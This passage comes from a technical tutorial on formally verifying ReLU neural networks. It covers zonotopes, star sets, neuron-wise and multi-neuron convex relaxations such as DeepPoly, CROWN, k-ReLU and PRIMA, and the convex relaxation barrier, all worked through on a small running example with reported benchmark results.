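These points z form a zonotope, made by adding the segments from 0 to each wᵢ. The sum of ReLUs is therefore the zonotope's support function.

In the running example, y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its zonotope is the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The largest value of z·x over the square is always reached at a corner, so y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂, 2x₁, x₁ − x₂), the same formula as in the previous section's lattice network.

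If some output weights are negative, we can collect the positive terms in one zonotope, P, and the negative terms in another, Q. The network then computes the support function of P minus that of Q, and its output is positive for some input exactly when P is not contained in Q. If P lies inside Q, it can't extend further than Q in any direction, so the output is never positive. If P has a point outside Q, a hyperplane separates that point from Q, and the output is positive in the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, pointing away from Q.

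For the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(2x₁), P is the square above and Q is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The square's corner (1, 1) is not on the segment. In the direction (0, 1), the square reaches 1 and the segment reaches only 0, so the network's output at (0, 1) is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If we reverse all the signs, the network is never positive, because the segment is a diagonal of the square and therefore lies inside it.

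### Checking whether one zonotope contains another

Zonotope containment was already useful to control engineers because a system never leaves its current set of states if every state it can reach at the next step lies inside that set. Kulmburg and Althoff (2021) proved in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* that containment is co-NP-complete. Checking whether a single point lies in a zonotope takes one linear program, but the inner zonotope can have exponentially many corners to check. With n generators in d dimensions, checking them all takes n^(d−1) time multiplied by a polynomial. Froese and colleagues used the equivalence with networks to show that non-containment is W[1]-hard when parameterized by d.

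A quick test often works anyway. Suppose both zonotopes have the same centre, and write each generator of the inner one as a combination of the outer one's generators. If the absolute values of the coefficients on each outer generator add up to at most 1, the inner zonotope is contained in the outer one. A single linear program can look for such coefficients. For the diagonal in the square, the inner generator (1, 0) is the sum of the outer generators (½, ½) and (½, -½). Each coefficient is 1, so the test succeeds.

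If the test fails, containment may still hold. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, found that the test's loss of precision was below 0.01 for nearly 98% of the zonotopes they tried. The loss tended to grow with the dimension. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, proved a bound on the test's error.

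*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives the best general guarantee so far. Its algorithm uses random directions to compute points of the inner zonotope and checks whether each point lies in the outer set. It either finds a point outside or reports that the inner zonotope fits in the outer set enlarged by a factor of order √(d/log d). This report is wrong only with a small probability that the user can choose in advance.

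No algorithm that gets information about the outer set only from polynomially many such checks can achieve a factor of smaller order. An algorithm that uses the generators of both zonotopes might do better.

### The largest norm over a zonotope

If all the output weights are positive, there is only one zonotope, and we can read the network's extremes from it. For a fixed z, the largest value of z·x over the input square of the running example is |z₁| + |z₂|, because each xᵢ can have the same sign as zᵢ. So the maximum of y₁ equals the maximum of |z₁| + |z₂| over the zonotope. The corners (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, -1) all give 2, which proves y₁ ≤ 2.5.

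The quantity |z₁| + |z₂| is the 1-norm of z. Maximising other norms over the zonotope gives the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If we measure changes by ordinary length, the constant for y₁ is the length of the longest vector in the square, which is 2.

The difficulty of maximising a norm depends on which norm it is. Finding the largest coordinate in absolute value takes only 2d easy maximisations. Maximising the 1-norm takes up to 2ᵈ, one for each choice of signs, so it is fixed-parameter tractable in the dimension d. For polytopes in half-space form, Knauer, König and Werner (2013) proved in *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* that maximising the p-norm, the p-th root of |z₁|ᵖ + … + |z_d|ᵖ, is W[1]-hard for every whole number p ≥ 2. Their result left the question open for zonotopes,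 which can need exponentially more inequalities than generators.

Several groups solved the zonotope case independently in 2026. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves W[1]-hardness for ordinary length, and an automated AI pipeline also found a proof for that case. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves W[1]-hardness for every rational p above 1. Cao, Qi and Wang also proved this.

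All four proofs rely on polygons inscribed in a circle, or in its p-norm equivalent. Such a polygon is a zonotope if it is symmetric about its centre. Only its corners lie on the circle, so maximising the length forces the choice of a corner, which can represent a node of a graph. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana check that the choices are consistent by attaching a unit vector to each one. Two equal unit vectors add up to a vector of length 2, while two different ones add up to a shorter vector.

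This maximum is easier to approximate than that of a general network when d is small, because no negative terms cancel the positive ones. One method replaces the zonotope with a similar one that has only about d log d/ε² generators, then lists the corners of the new zonotope. The replacement changes the zonotope's size by a factor of at most 1 + ε.

High accuracy still takes a lot of computation. An older sampling method needs (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ steps times a polynomial, and the first factor is about 3.3 × 10¹¹ for an error of 1% in five dimensions. The method of Cao, Qi and Wang reduces the dependence on accuracy to ε^(−(d−1)/2), which is 10,000 in the same case, but this is also multiplied by a factor that depends on d and by a polynomial. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that no method can remove d from the exponent of 1/ε altogether unless W[1]-hard problems are tractable.

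### What this means for trained networks

These theorems concern the worst case as networks grow, so they don't predict how long a particular network will take to analyze. The best tools settle every ACAS Xu query, although the general problem is NP-hard. A query can be easy for reasons unrelated to the number of inputs, such as having few unstable neurons or a property that holds by a wide margin.

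It is harder to say which trained networks are easy in general. Small weights and sparse connections aren't enough, because the clique networks have both. Froese and colleagues say that one would need assumptions that keep the number of linear regions small, but that it isn't clear which such assumptions are natural or whether real networks satisfy them.

Another option is to choose an architecture that is easier to verify. If all the weights after the first layer are nonnegative, as they are for y₁, the output is a convex function of the input. Finding its minimum takes polynomial time, and its maximum over a box is always at one of the 2ᵈ corners. With five inputs, running the network 32 times gives the exact maximum, however many neurons it has. But such a network can represent only convex functions.

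## Enclosing the set neuron by neuron with one convex shape

Exact methods can be slow because each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces. An enclosure can avoid this by never splitting the set. The ReLU's graph is the bent line of points (z, a) where a = max(0, z). For each unstable neuron, we replace this graph with a convex region that contains it, so the running time stays polynomial.

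### Three regions around one ReLU

Suppose a neuron's input z ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Its convex hull is the triangle with these three corners, which consists of the points satisfying

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality comes from the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). The triangle has base −l and height u, so its area is −lu/2, and no smaller convex region contains the graph. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) was an early paper to use this triangle relaxation. It added a linear approximation of the whole network to a solver that searches through the sign patterns.

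A zonotope can't have a triangular face, because the edges of each face come in parallel pairs. It needs a parallelogram instead, and Albarghouthi derives the smallest one. Its left and right sides are vertical, at z = l and z = u, and its bottom edge is the line a = λz for some slope λ between 0 and 1. The top edge has the same slope and must lie on or above both (l, 0) and (u, u), so the vertical distance between the two edges must be at least −λl and at least u(1 − λ). The first bound grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the parallelogram is smallest when they are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). Its top edge is then the same as the triangle's, and its area is −lu, twice that of the triangle.

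A verifier can also keep the triangle's upper line but only one lower line, a ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), uses these two lines for each neuron. So does CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Both choose α for each neuron separately. The usual rule is α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 otherwise, because that gives the smaller area. With α = u/(u − l), the two lines are parallel and enclose the zonotope's parallelogram, as *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) points out.

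The areas for two input ranges are:

| Region | z in [-2, 2] | z in [-1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | 1.5 |
| Two lines, with the better α | 4 | 2 |
| Parallelogram | 4 | 3 |
| Box | 8 | 12 |

For a smooth activation, the convex hull of the graph has curved edges, but a parallelogram can still enclose it. For tanh over [l, u], we can set λ to the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. The slope in between is never below λ, so tanh(z) − λz never decreases and is lowest at l and highest at u. Over [-1, 1], λ is 0.42 and the parallelogram is 0.68 high.

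### Pushing a zonotope through a layer

The parallelogram consists of the points a = λz + η + ηε, where η = −lu/(2(u − l)) is half its height and ε is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. To apply this to neuron i, we multiply the i-th entry of the centre and of every generator by λ, add η to the i-th entry of the centre, and add one new generator with η in position i and zeros elsewhere. Stable neurons need no new generator because a zonotope represents them exactly. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still adds one generator per unstable neuron.

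In the running example, both inputs range over [-2, 2], so λ = 1/2 and η = 1/2. This gives

a₁ = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½ + ½ε₁ and a₂ = ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½ + ½ε₂.

Adding them gives y₁ = x₁ + 1 + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂, which ranges over [-1, 3]. The lower end is negative because the parallelogram extends below zero, even though no ReLU outputs a negative number.

The zonotope of hidden values has area 7, while the box from interval arithmetic has area 4 and the exact set has area 2. The zonotope still gives a better upper bound on y₁ than the box (3 instead of 4), because it records that both neurons depend on the same inputs. We can also combine the two enclosures by intersecting the zonotope's interval for y₁, [-1, 3], with the box's, [0, 4], which gives [0, 3].

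### Pushing a star through a layer

A star can represent the triangle exactly, at the price of larger linear programs. Let c be the i-th entry of the star's centre and v the i-th row of its basis matrix, so that z = c + v·α. Tran and colleagues add a new coefficient β, which stands for the neuron's output. They set the i-th entry and row to zero and give β a basis vector with a 1 in position i. Substituting z = c + v·α into the triangle's three inequalities gives three constraints:

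- −β ≤ 0
- v·α − β ≤ −c
- β − (u/(u − l)) v·α ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

The published pseudocode gives the last constant as ul(1 − c)/(u − l), which is presumably a misprint. In the running example, this formula gives −1, but the correct constant is 1. With −1, the first neuron's constraints contradict one another, so the star is empty and any property, even a false one, would pass verification.

With the right constant, the star has four coefficients (x₁, x₂ and one for each neuron) and ten constraints. Adding the two upper constraints gives y₁ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, and solving a linear program confirms that 3 is the maximum. The minimum is 0. In general, N unstable neurons add N coefficients and 3N constraints, so an ACAS Xu star can grow to 305 coefficients and 910 constraints. Exact stars are much smaller, but there can be a huge number of them.

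### Substituting lines backwards

The two-line methods compute bounds without storing a set. To find an upper bound on an output, they write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. They replace each value with a positive weight by its upper line and each value with a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's values, and they repeat the step until only the inputs remain. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute, so they don't need a linear program.

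Substituting both upper lines into y₁ = a₁ + a₂ gives y₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The lower bound is 0 with α = 0, -1 with α = ½ (the same as for the zonotope), and -2 with α = 1. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, adjusts the α of every neuron by gradient steps to improve the final bound.

So every neuron-wise enclosure gives an upper bound of 3, which is too loose to prove y₁ ≤ 2.5. At the input (1, 0), both z₁ and z₂ equal 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5, although the ReLU gives 1. Ruling out these outputs requires an inequality that involves both neurons, such as a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2. The next section covers such inequalities.

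### How the error grows with depth

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). Doubling both l and u doubles the length of the range [l, u] and also doubles this error. In the first hidden layer, l and u are exact, because z is a linear function of the inputs. In later layers, they come from an enclosure that is already too large, so the errors compound.

A loose range can also make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose we add a neuron that computes ReLU(y₁ − 2) to the running example. It always outputs 0, since y₁ never exceeds 2. But y₁ can reach 3 in the star, so the neuron looks unstable and gets an output range of [0, 1]. With the zonotope, the range is [-0.75, 1].

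Tran and colleagues tested the enclosures on the 17 ACAS Xu queries from their exact experiments. The property holds in all 17, and they proved it in 5 with the zonotope, 6 with their version of DeepPoly, and 14 with the star. The zonotope took about a tenth of a second or less per query, and the star took 6 to 14 seconds on one core. Their version of DeepPoly took about as long as the star on most queries, but it found the neurons' ranges with linear programs, which backward substitution makes unnecessary.

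They also searched for the largest change that each method could prove harmless when applied to every pixel of a digit image. On two networks with a single hidden layer, all three enclosures gave the same answer to within the search's tolerance. On a network with five hidden layers and 250 neurons, the zonotope reached 0.0087, DeepPoly 0.0095 and the star 0.0101. On a smaller five-layer network, the star proved 0.0048 and the exact method at least 0.0058, so the star's result was at least 17% below the true value.

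*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* measured the output ranges directly, for the input set of the first ACAS Xu property. The table gives averages over the networks for the first output:

| Method | Width of the range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope (the CORA toolbox) | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |
| Two lines (α-CROWN) | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| Star (NNV, the tool of Tran and colleagues) | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
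| Quadratic constraints with polytope propagation | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the propagation |

The last method, which is the paper's own, also encloses the reachable set, so the true average width is at most 93.1. The star's ranges are on average at least 3.6 times as wide as the true ranges, and the zonotope's are at least 56 times as wide.

Zonotopes do much better with tanh. The same paper compared the tools on random tanh networks of 27 different sizes. CORA's zonotopes gave ranges 10% to 36% wider than the paper's own method, which was again the baseline, while NNV's stars gave ranges 36% to 104% wider. A likely reason is that stars have an advantage with ReLU because they represent the triangle exactly, which they can't do with tanh's curved hull.

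### Fewer generators and fewer linear programs

A zonotope gains a generator at every unstable neuron and never loses one. For ACAS Xu, 305 generators are manageable. But in a large image network, storing the zonotope for a layer of 10,000 neurons that follows 100,000 unstable ones could take a billion numbers. Albarghouthi notes that tools therefore occasionally remove some generators.

To stay sound, a tool must replace the removed generators with something that covers them. The simplest choice is the smallest box around their sum, whose half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the removed generators' entries in that coordinate. In the running example, the output zonotope has centre (1, 0) and generators (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (½, -½). If we replace the last two, the box has half-widths 1 and 1. Its sides are parallel to the first two generators, so we can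 merge the box with those generators, leaving only (2, 0) and (0, 2).

The reduction doesn't change the ranges of y₁ and y₂, because a box keeps the range of every coordinate. But the set grows in other directions. For example, the range of y₁ + y₂ widens from [-2, 4] to [-3, 5]. The next affine layer would mix the coordinates and turn this loss into wider neuron ranges.

The best generators to replace are therefore those that are short or nearly parallel to an axis. A common rule, from Girard's work on hybrid systems, scores each generator by the sum of its entries' absolute values minus the largest of those values, then replaces the lowest-scoring generators. A generator parallel to an axis scores 0, and replacing it loses no precision.

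Each unstable ReLU adds a generator that is initially parallel to an axis. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) uses this in the CH-Zonotope, a zonotope plus a box. The box stores the ReLU errors using one number per neuron instead of one vector. The box must be converted to ordinary generators before the next affine map, so this saves space within a layer but doesn't replace reduction.

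The slowest step with stars is finding the neurons' ranges, which takes two linear programs per neuron. A relaxed star solves fewer of them. It first computes a quick range for every neuron, for example with a zonotope. It then ranks the unstable neurons by the area of their triangles, −lu/2, and solves linear programs only for a chosen fraction with the largest areas. The others keep their quick ranges. This is sound because a wider range only raises the upper line. If the true range is [-2, 2] and the quick one is [-3, 3], the line's height at z = 0 rises from 1 to 1.5.

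If a layer has 50 unstable neurons, refining only half of them reduces the number of linear programs from 100 to 50. The user can trade precision for time by refining a smaller fraction. If none are refined, the only linear programs left are those that check the property itself.

### Template polytopes

Another way to control the size of the shape is to fix the directions of its faces in advance. A template polytope is the set of outputs y with cᵢ·y ≤ dᵢ for a fixed list of directions cᵢ. Each dᵢ is an upper bound on cᵢ·f(x) over the input set, so it bounds the support function of the reachable set in that direction. Any of the methods above can compute these bounds, handling different directions in parallel. A box is the template polytope whose directions are the positive and negative coordinate axes.

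Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, distinguish two sources of error. The directions may not fit the shape of the reachable set, and the bounds dᵢ may be loose. They reduce the first error by deriving the directions from the network's weights:

1. Start with the face directions of the input set, as the rows of a matrix C.
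2. At an affine layer with matrix W, replace C with CW⁻¹. If Cx ≤ d and y = Wx + b, then CW⁻¹(y − b) ≤ d, so these are exactly the face directions of the image. If W has no inverse, use its pseudoinverse, the closest substitute.
3. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, add the directions in which the image is completely flat.
4. At a ReLU layer, add the negative axis directions, since the ReLU cuts the set off at zero.
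5. At the end, drop one of any two directions that are nearly the same. They used a cosine above 0.98, which means an angle of less than about 11 degrees.

If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, step 2 is only a heuristic, because an exact image could need a very large number of faces.

In the running example, ignoring lengths, the square's four directions become ±(1, 1) and ±(1, -1) after the first layer. The ReLU adds (-1, 0) and (0, -1). The last layer turns these six directions into ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1), (-1, -1) and (-1, 1). With exact bounds, three of them give y₁ ≤ 2, y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0, which describe the reachable triangle exactly, and the other three give redundant inequalities. The smallest box around the triangle has twice the triangle's area.

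Even with well-chosen directions, the enclosure is loose if the bounds are loose. With the triangle relaxation, the bound in the direction (1, 0) is still 3. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore split the input box repeatedly and apply DeepPoly to each part until the bound is accurate enough. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, this took 214 seconds for 426 directions over 12 time steps. A method that uses only boxes took 19 seconds but gave larger sets.

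Checking a property such as y₁ ≤ 2.5 requires a bound in only one direction at the output, but bounding the hidden layers in more directions can tighten the ranges of the next layer's neurons. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* uses templates this way for ACAS Xu. The templates include the axes and 25 singular vectors of the next weight matrix, the directions that the next affine map stretches most. To find each bound, the paper describes the ReLU exactly by a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(z − a) ≥ 0, then solves a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program that can use quadratic inequalities.

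Compared with interval arithmetic, the neurons' ranges were 39% narrower on average in the fifth hidden layer and 62% narrower in the sixth. Adding the directions ±eᵢ ± eⱼ, which relate pairs of neurons, made the ranges in the deepest layer 96% to 98% narrower. However, 50 neurons have 4,900 such directions, and even without them, each bound in the sixth layer took about 14 seconds.

Much of the error in the final bounds comes from these intermediate ranges. In the paper, giving α-CROWN the tighter ranges and changing nothing else shrank its output ranges by about a third.

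### Bounding the set from inside

An inner bound, meaning a set contained in the true reachable set, limits how much of an enclosure can be excess, because the true set lies between the two. The enclosure alone doesn't provide this limit. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (Kopetzki and Günnemann, 2020) uses zonotopes to compute both.

For each sign pattern of a layer's inputs z, their inner method looks for a smaller zonotope inside the part of the input zonotope that has that pattern. It multiplies each generator gᵢ by a factor sᵢ between 0 and 1 and shifts the centre by δᵢgᵢ. The condition |δᵢ| ≤ 1 − sᵢ keeps the new zonotope inside the old one, and further inequalities keep every coordinate on the side of zero that the pattern specifies. All these conditions are linear, so a linear program can maximise the sum of the factors sᵢ. Setting the negative coordinates to zero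 then applies the ReLU exactly.

This works surprisingly well on the running example. For the pattern with both neurons active, the linear program shrinks the first generator to zero, keeps the second at full length, and moves the centre to (1, 1), which gives the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The two patterns with one active neuron give the segments from the origin to (2, 0) and to (0, 2), and the pattern with no active neurons gives the origin. The output layer maps the three segments to the three edges of the reachable triangle.

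This inner set has no area, but its ranges of [0, 2] for y₁ and [-2, 2] for y₂ are exact. Maximising the area for each pattern instead would give a zonotope that fills half of the active part. The range for y₁ would stay the same, but the range for y₂ would shrink to [-1.5, 1.5]. Which objective is better depends on whether the user wants to know the set's extent or its volume.

The maximum of y₁ is between 2 and 3, and the star's range, [0, 3], is at most 1.5 times as long as the exact range. If the two bounds were equal, both would be exact. The inner bound also disproves y₁ ≤ 1.5, but y₁ ≤ 2.5 remains undecided until someone tightens the enclosure, because 2.5 lies between the two bounds.

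A layer with R unstable neurons has up to 2ᴿ patterns, so Kopetzki and Günnemann let the user limit the number of zonotopes. Above that limit, the inner method drops the smallest ones. Their outer method also works pattern by pattern, but it has to cover the whole reachable set, so it merges the smallest zonotopes into a box. If a single zonotope meets too many patterns, the outer method uses one box for all of them. On the running example, a limit below four patterns would give the interval bound of 4 again.

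For classifiers, they compute the predicted class's smallest lead over each rival, using one simple formula per zonotope. If every lead is positive on the outer set, no allowed change alters the label, and if any lead is negative on the inner set, at least one allowed change does. In their tests, the inner method found about as many failures as a standard gradient-based attack when each pixel could vary independently, and more when the pixels varied together, as when an image brightens. They used small networks and first compressed the images to 30 numbers.

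A list of corners can also serve as an inner bound. In *UR4NNV*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) follow one random path through the sign patterns. At each unstable neuron, they keep the corners on one randomly chosen side. They replace each corner on the other side with a single point, where a segment from it to a kept corner crosses z = 0. All these points lie in the polytope, so their convex hull does too, and the list never gets longer. If the final polytope enters the unsafe set, the property is false. Otherwise they try another path.

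The inner method disproved 39 of the properties in a test on 44 ACAS Xu queries with a one-minute limit. Zonotopes, DeepPoly and over-approximate stars settled none of the 44. That result is weak evidence of how tight the enclosures are, because 43 of the properties are false and no sound enclosure can prove a false property. Marabou, the exact solver, settled all 44 in 52,515 seconds. Running the inner method first and passing only the undecided queries to Marabou reduced the total to 10,861 seconds. The comparison didn't include a gradient-based attack, which might have found many of the same violations.

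When no path leads to a violation, Liang and colleagues report a confidence level, which is the share of sampled outputs that fall within the convex hull of the polytopes found so far. This level does not prove that the property holds. For the seventh property, it settled at about 40%, although Marabou had found that the property is false.

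## Computing the hull of several neurons jointly

The neuron-wise enclosures all gave an upper bound of 3 for y₁. To get a tighter bound, a method has to use the fact that the neurons of a layer share their inputs, which means computing convex hulls in more dimensions.

### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on every method that finds a range for each neuron and then replaces each activation with a convex region over that range. Zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN all work this way. None of these methods can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every unstable neuron, with all the ranges computed by linear programs of the same kind.

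Salman and colleagues proved that dual methods have the same limit. These methods keep the exact ReLU equations but let the solver violate them for a penalty, then search for the penalties that give the best bound. The best penalties give exactly the same bound as the triangles.

They then measured how far this limit is from the truth. Solving the linear programs for every neuron took a cluster of 1,000 nodes, and the experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or could get wrong after an allowed change.

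| Training | Largest change per pixel | Robust error (exact solver) | Best neuron-wise bound | Fast neuron-wise bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On the worst changes an attack finds | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make a neuron-wise bound small | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact solver gives a range for the true error when it runs out of time on some images. For the network with ordinary training, even the best neuron-wise bound is at least nearly twice the true error. The barrier matters much less for networks trained using such a bound.

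They also compared the largest change the bounds proved harmless with the smallest harmful change an attack found. On the digit networks with the first two kinds of training, the two differed by a factor of 1.5 to 5. Some of that gap may come from the attack, which can miss smaller harmful changes.

The loss comes from bounding each input only by its own range. Salman and colleagues show that if the inputs z of a ReLU layer can take any values in a box, the triangles together describe the convex hull of the whole layer. A joint hull can therefore be smaller only if it takes into account that z doesn't fill the box.

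### The joint hull of the running example

In the running example, z fills only the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. We want the convex hull of all the points (z₁, z₂, a₁, a₂), which lie in four dimensions. The ReLUs are linear on each quarter of the diamond, so the corners of the hull can only come from the corners of the quarters. There are five of these:

(0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (-2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, -2, 0, 0).

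These five points in four dimensions don't all lie in one hyperplane, so they form a simplex. A simplex with five corners has five facets, each containing all the corners but one. The inequalities a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ z₁ and a₂ ≥ z₂ give four of them. For example, a₁ ≥ 0 gives a facet because a₁ = 0 at every corner except (2, 0, 2, 0).

The remaining facet leaves out the origin, so we can write it as pz₁ + qz₂ + ra₁ + sa₂ = 1. The corner (-2, 0, 0, 0) gives p = -½, and (0, -2, 0, 0) gives q = -½. Then (2, 0, 2, 0) gives -1 + 2r = 1, so r = 1, and in the same way s = 1. The origin makes the left side 0, so the hull lies on the side where

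a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2.

This also follows directly from the identity max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2, which gives a₁ + a₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2. The last term is at most 1 on the diamond.

The two triangles together give only a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 + (z₁ + z₂)/2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the joint hull gives y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁, which is at most 2. This proves y₁ ≤ 2.5, and the bound is exact. Over the diamond, the two triangles allow a region with a four-dimensional volume of 10/3, while the joint hull has a volume of 2/3.

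### One ReLU together with its affine map

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) also gets past the barrier, but still handles one neuron at a time. It relates a neuron's output to all the inputs of the affine map that produces z, where the triangle uses only z itself, and takes the convex hull over a box of those inputs. Anderson and colleagues had earlier described the same hull with a mixed-integer program that needs an extra variable for each neuron.

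To state the inequalities simply, let tᵢ run from 0 to 1 as input i moves from the end of its range that makes z smallest to the end that makes z largest. Let cᵢ be the amount by which this raises z. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I are at 0 and all the others are at 1. Then the upper side of the hull consists of the inequalities

a ≤ (the sum of cᵢtᵢ over I) + ℓ(I)tₕ,

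for every set I and further input h such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but ℓ(I) becomes negative when h joins I.

We only need to check the inequality at the corners of the box, because the ReLU is convex and the right side is linear. If tₕ = 1, the right side is the largest value z can have given the inputs in I, and it isn't negative. If tₕ = 0, z is at most the sum over I plus a negative number, so z is below the right side.

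For a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on the square, this gives a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. The triangle's upper line, a₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, is only the average of the two. The other neuron has a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives y₁ ≤ 2, so this method proves the property too.

A neuron with 50 inputs can have up to 3.2 × 10¹⁵ of these inequalities, but a solver never has to list them all. Given a point that the current linear program allows, it can find the most violated inequality by sorting the inputs by tᵢ and adding them to I, smallest first, until it reaches the input h that would make ℓ(I) negative. At x = (1, 0), the triangle allows a₁ = 1.5. The values of t are 1 and ½, so x₂ goes into I and x₁ becomes h. The resulting inequality, a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, limits a₁ to 1 here and so excludes the point. A refined version of this search takes time proportional to the number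 of inputs.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this. OptC2V adds violated inequalities to a linear program, and FastC2V uses them to improve the upper lines in backward substitution. In their tests, FastC2V proved more than the full triangle linear program, which no method limited by the barrier can do.

The method's weakness is that it assumes a layer's inputs fill a box. This is true in the first layer, which is why the result for y₁ is exact. In the second layer the inputs are the hidden values a, and the method would treat them as filling the square [0, 2] × [0, 2], without using a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 when it builds the hull.

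### Exact hulls for small groups

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced k-ReLU, which computes joint hulls for groups of k neurons. Their introductory example has the same first layer as ours. For each group, the method takes four steps:

1. Enclose the possible inputs of the group in a polytope P, by bounding every sum of the zᵢ with coefficients -1, 0 or 1.
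2. Split P into up to 2ᵏ parts, one for each sign pattern.
3. Apply the ReLUs to each part, which gives a flat polytope in the 2k dimensions of the group's inputs and outputs.
4. Compute the exact convex hull of all these polytopes and add its inequalities to the linear program for the network.

If P is smaller than the box around it, the result is usually strictly tighter than the triangles. Singh and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons, when each pixel could change by up to 0.015. The box around the ten outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with single neurons, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. The volumes differ so much because the box has ten dimensions. If the reduction were spread evenly over the outputs, each range would be about 5 times narrower with pairs than with single neurons, and about 8 times narrower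 with groups of three.

For a small convolutional network, the verifier kPoly proved 20 of 100 images robust when it bounded neurons one at a time and 35 when it bounded them in groups. But the exact hulls are slow to compute, so kPoly can use only a small number of groups, which mostly don't overlap. If it divides 100 neurons into groups of three, it covers at most 99 of the 4,950 pairs.

### Overlapping groups

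Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022) observe in *PRIMA* that many small overlapping groups of neurons can capture most of the dependencies in a layer. They sort the neurons by the size of their single-neuron relaxations, divide them into sets of, say, 100, and choose groups of three within each set so that no two groups share more than one neuron. Because no pair occurs twice, a set of 100 has at most 1,650 groups out of 161,700 possible ones, and these can still cover nearly every pair in the set.

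The choice of groups matters less than their number. In a test on 100 images, it took about twice as many random groups to tighten the bounds as much as the chosen groups did. A tenth of the chosen groups gave 37% of the improvement from using all of them.

For each group, PRIMA needs a polytope that encloses the inputs. Projecting the layer's full input polytope onto k coordinates would usually take too long, so PRIMA bounds the same sums as k-ReLU, with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. Excluding the all-zero case, there are 3ᵏ − 1 sums, which is 8 for pairs, 26 for groups of three and 80 for groups of four. DeepPoly, or a GPU version of it, computes the bounds. In the running example, the eight bounds include ±z₁ ± z₂ ≤ 2, so they describe the diamond exactly. In deeper layers, the bounds come from a neuron-wise enclosure and are looser.

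### Splitting, bounding and lifting

k-ReLU computes each group's hull in 2k dimensions at once. PRIMA's split-bound-lift method adds the outputs one at a time, so most of the hulls have fewer dimensions. On the running example, it works as follows.

First it splits the diamond along z₁ = 0 and then splits each half along z₂ = 0. Next it adds the output a₂. In the half where z₁ ≤ 0, one quarter has a₂ = z₂ and the other has a₂ = 0. In the coordinates (z₁, z₂, a₂), these are two flat triangles, and their convex hull is a tetrahedron with the inequalities

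z₁ ≤ 0, a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ z₂ and a₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2.

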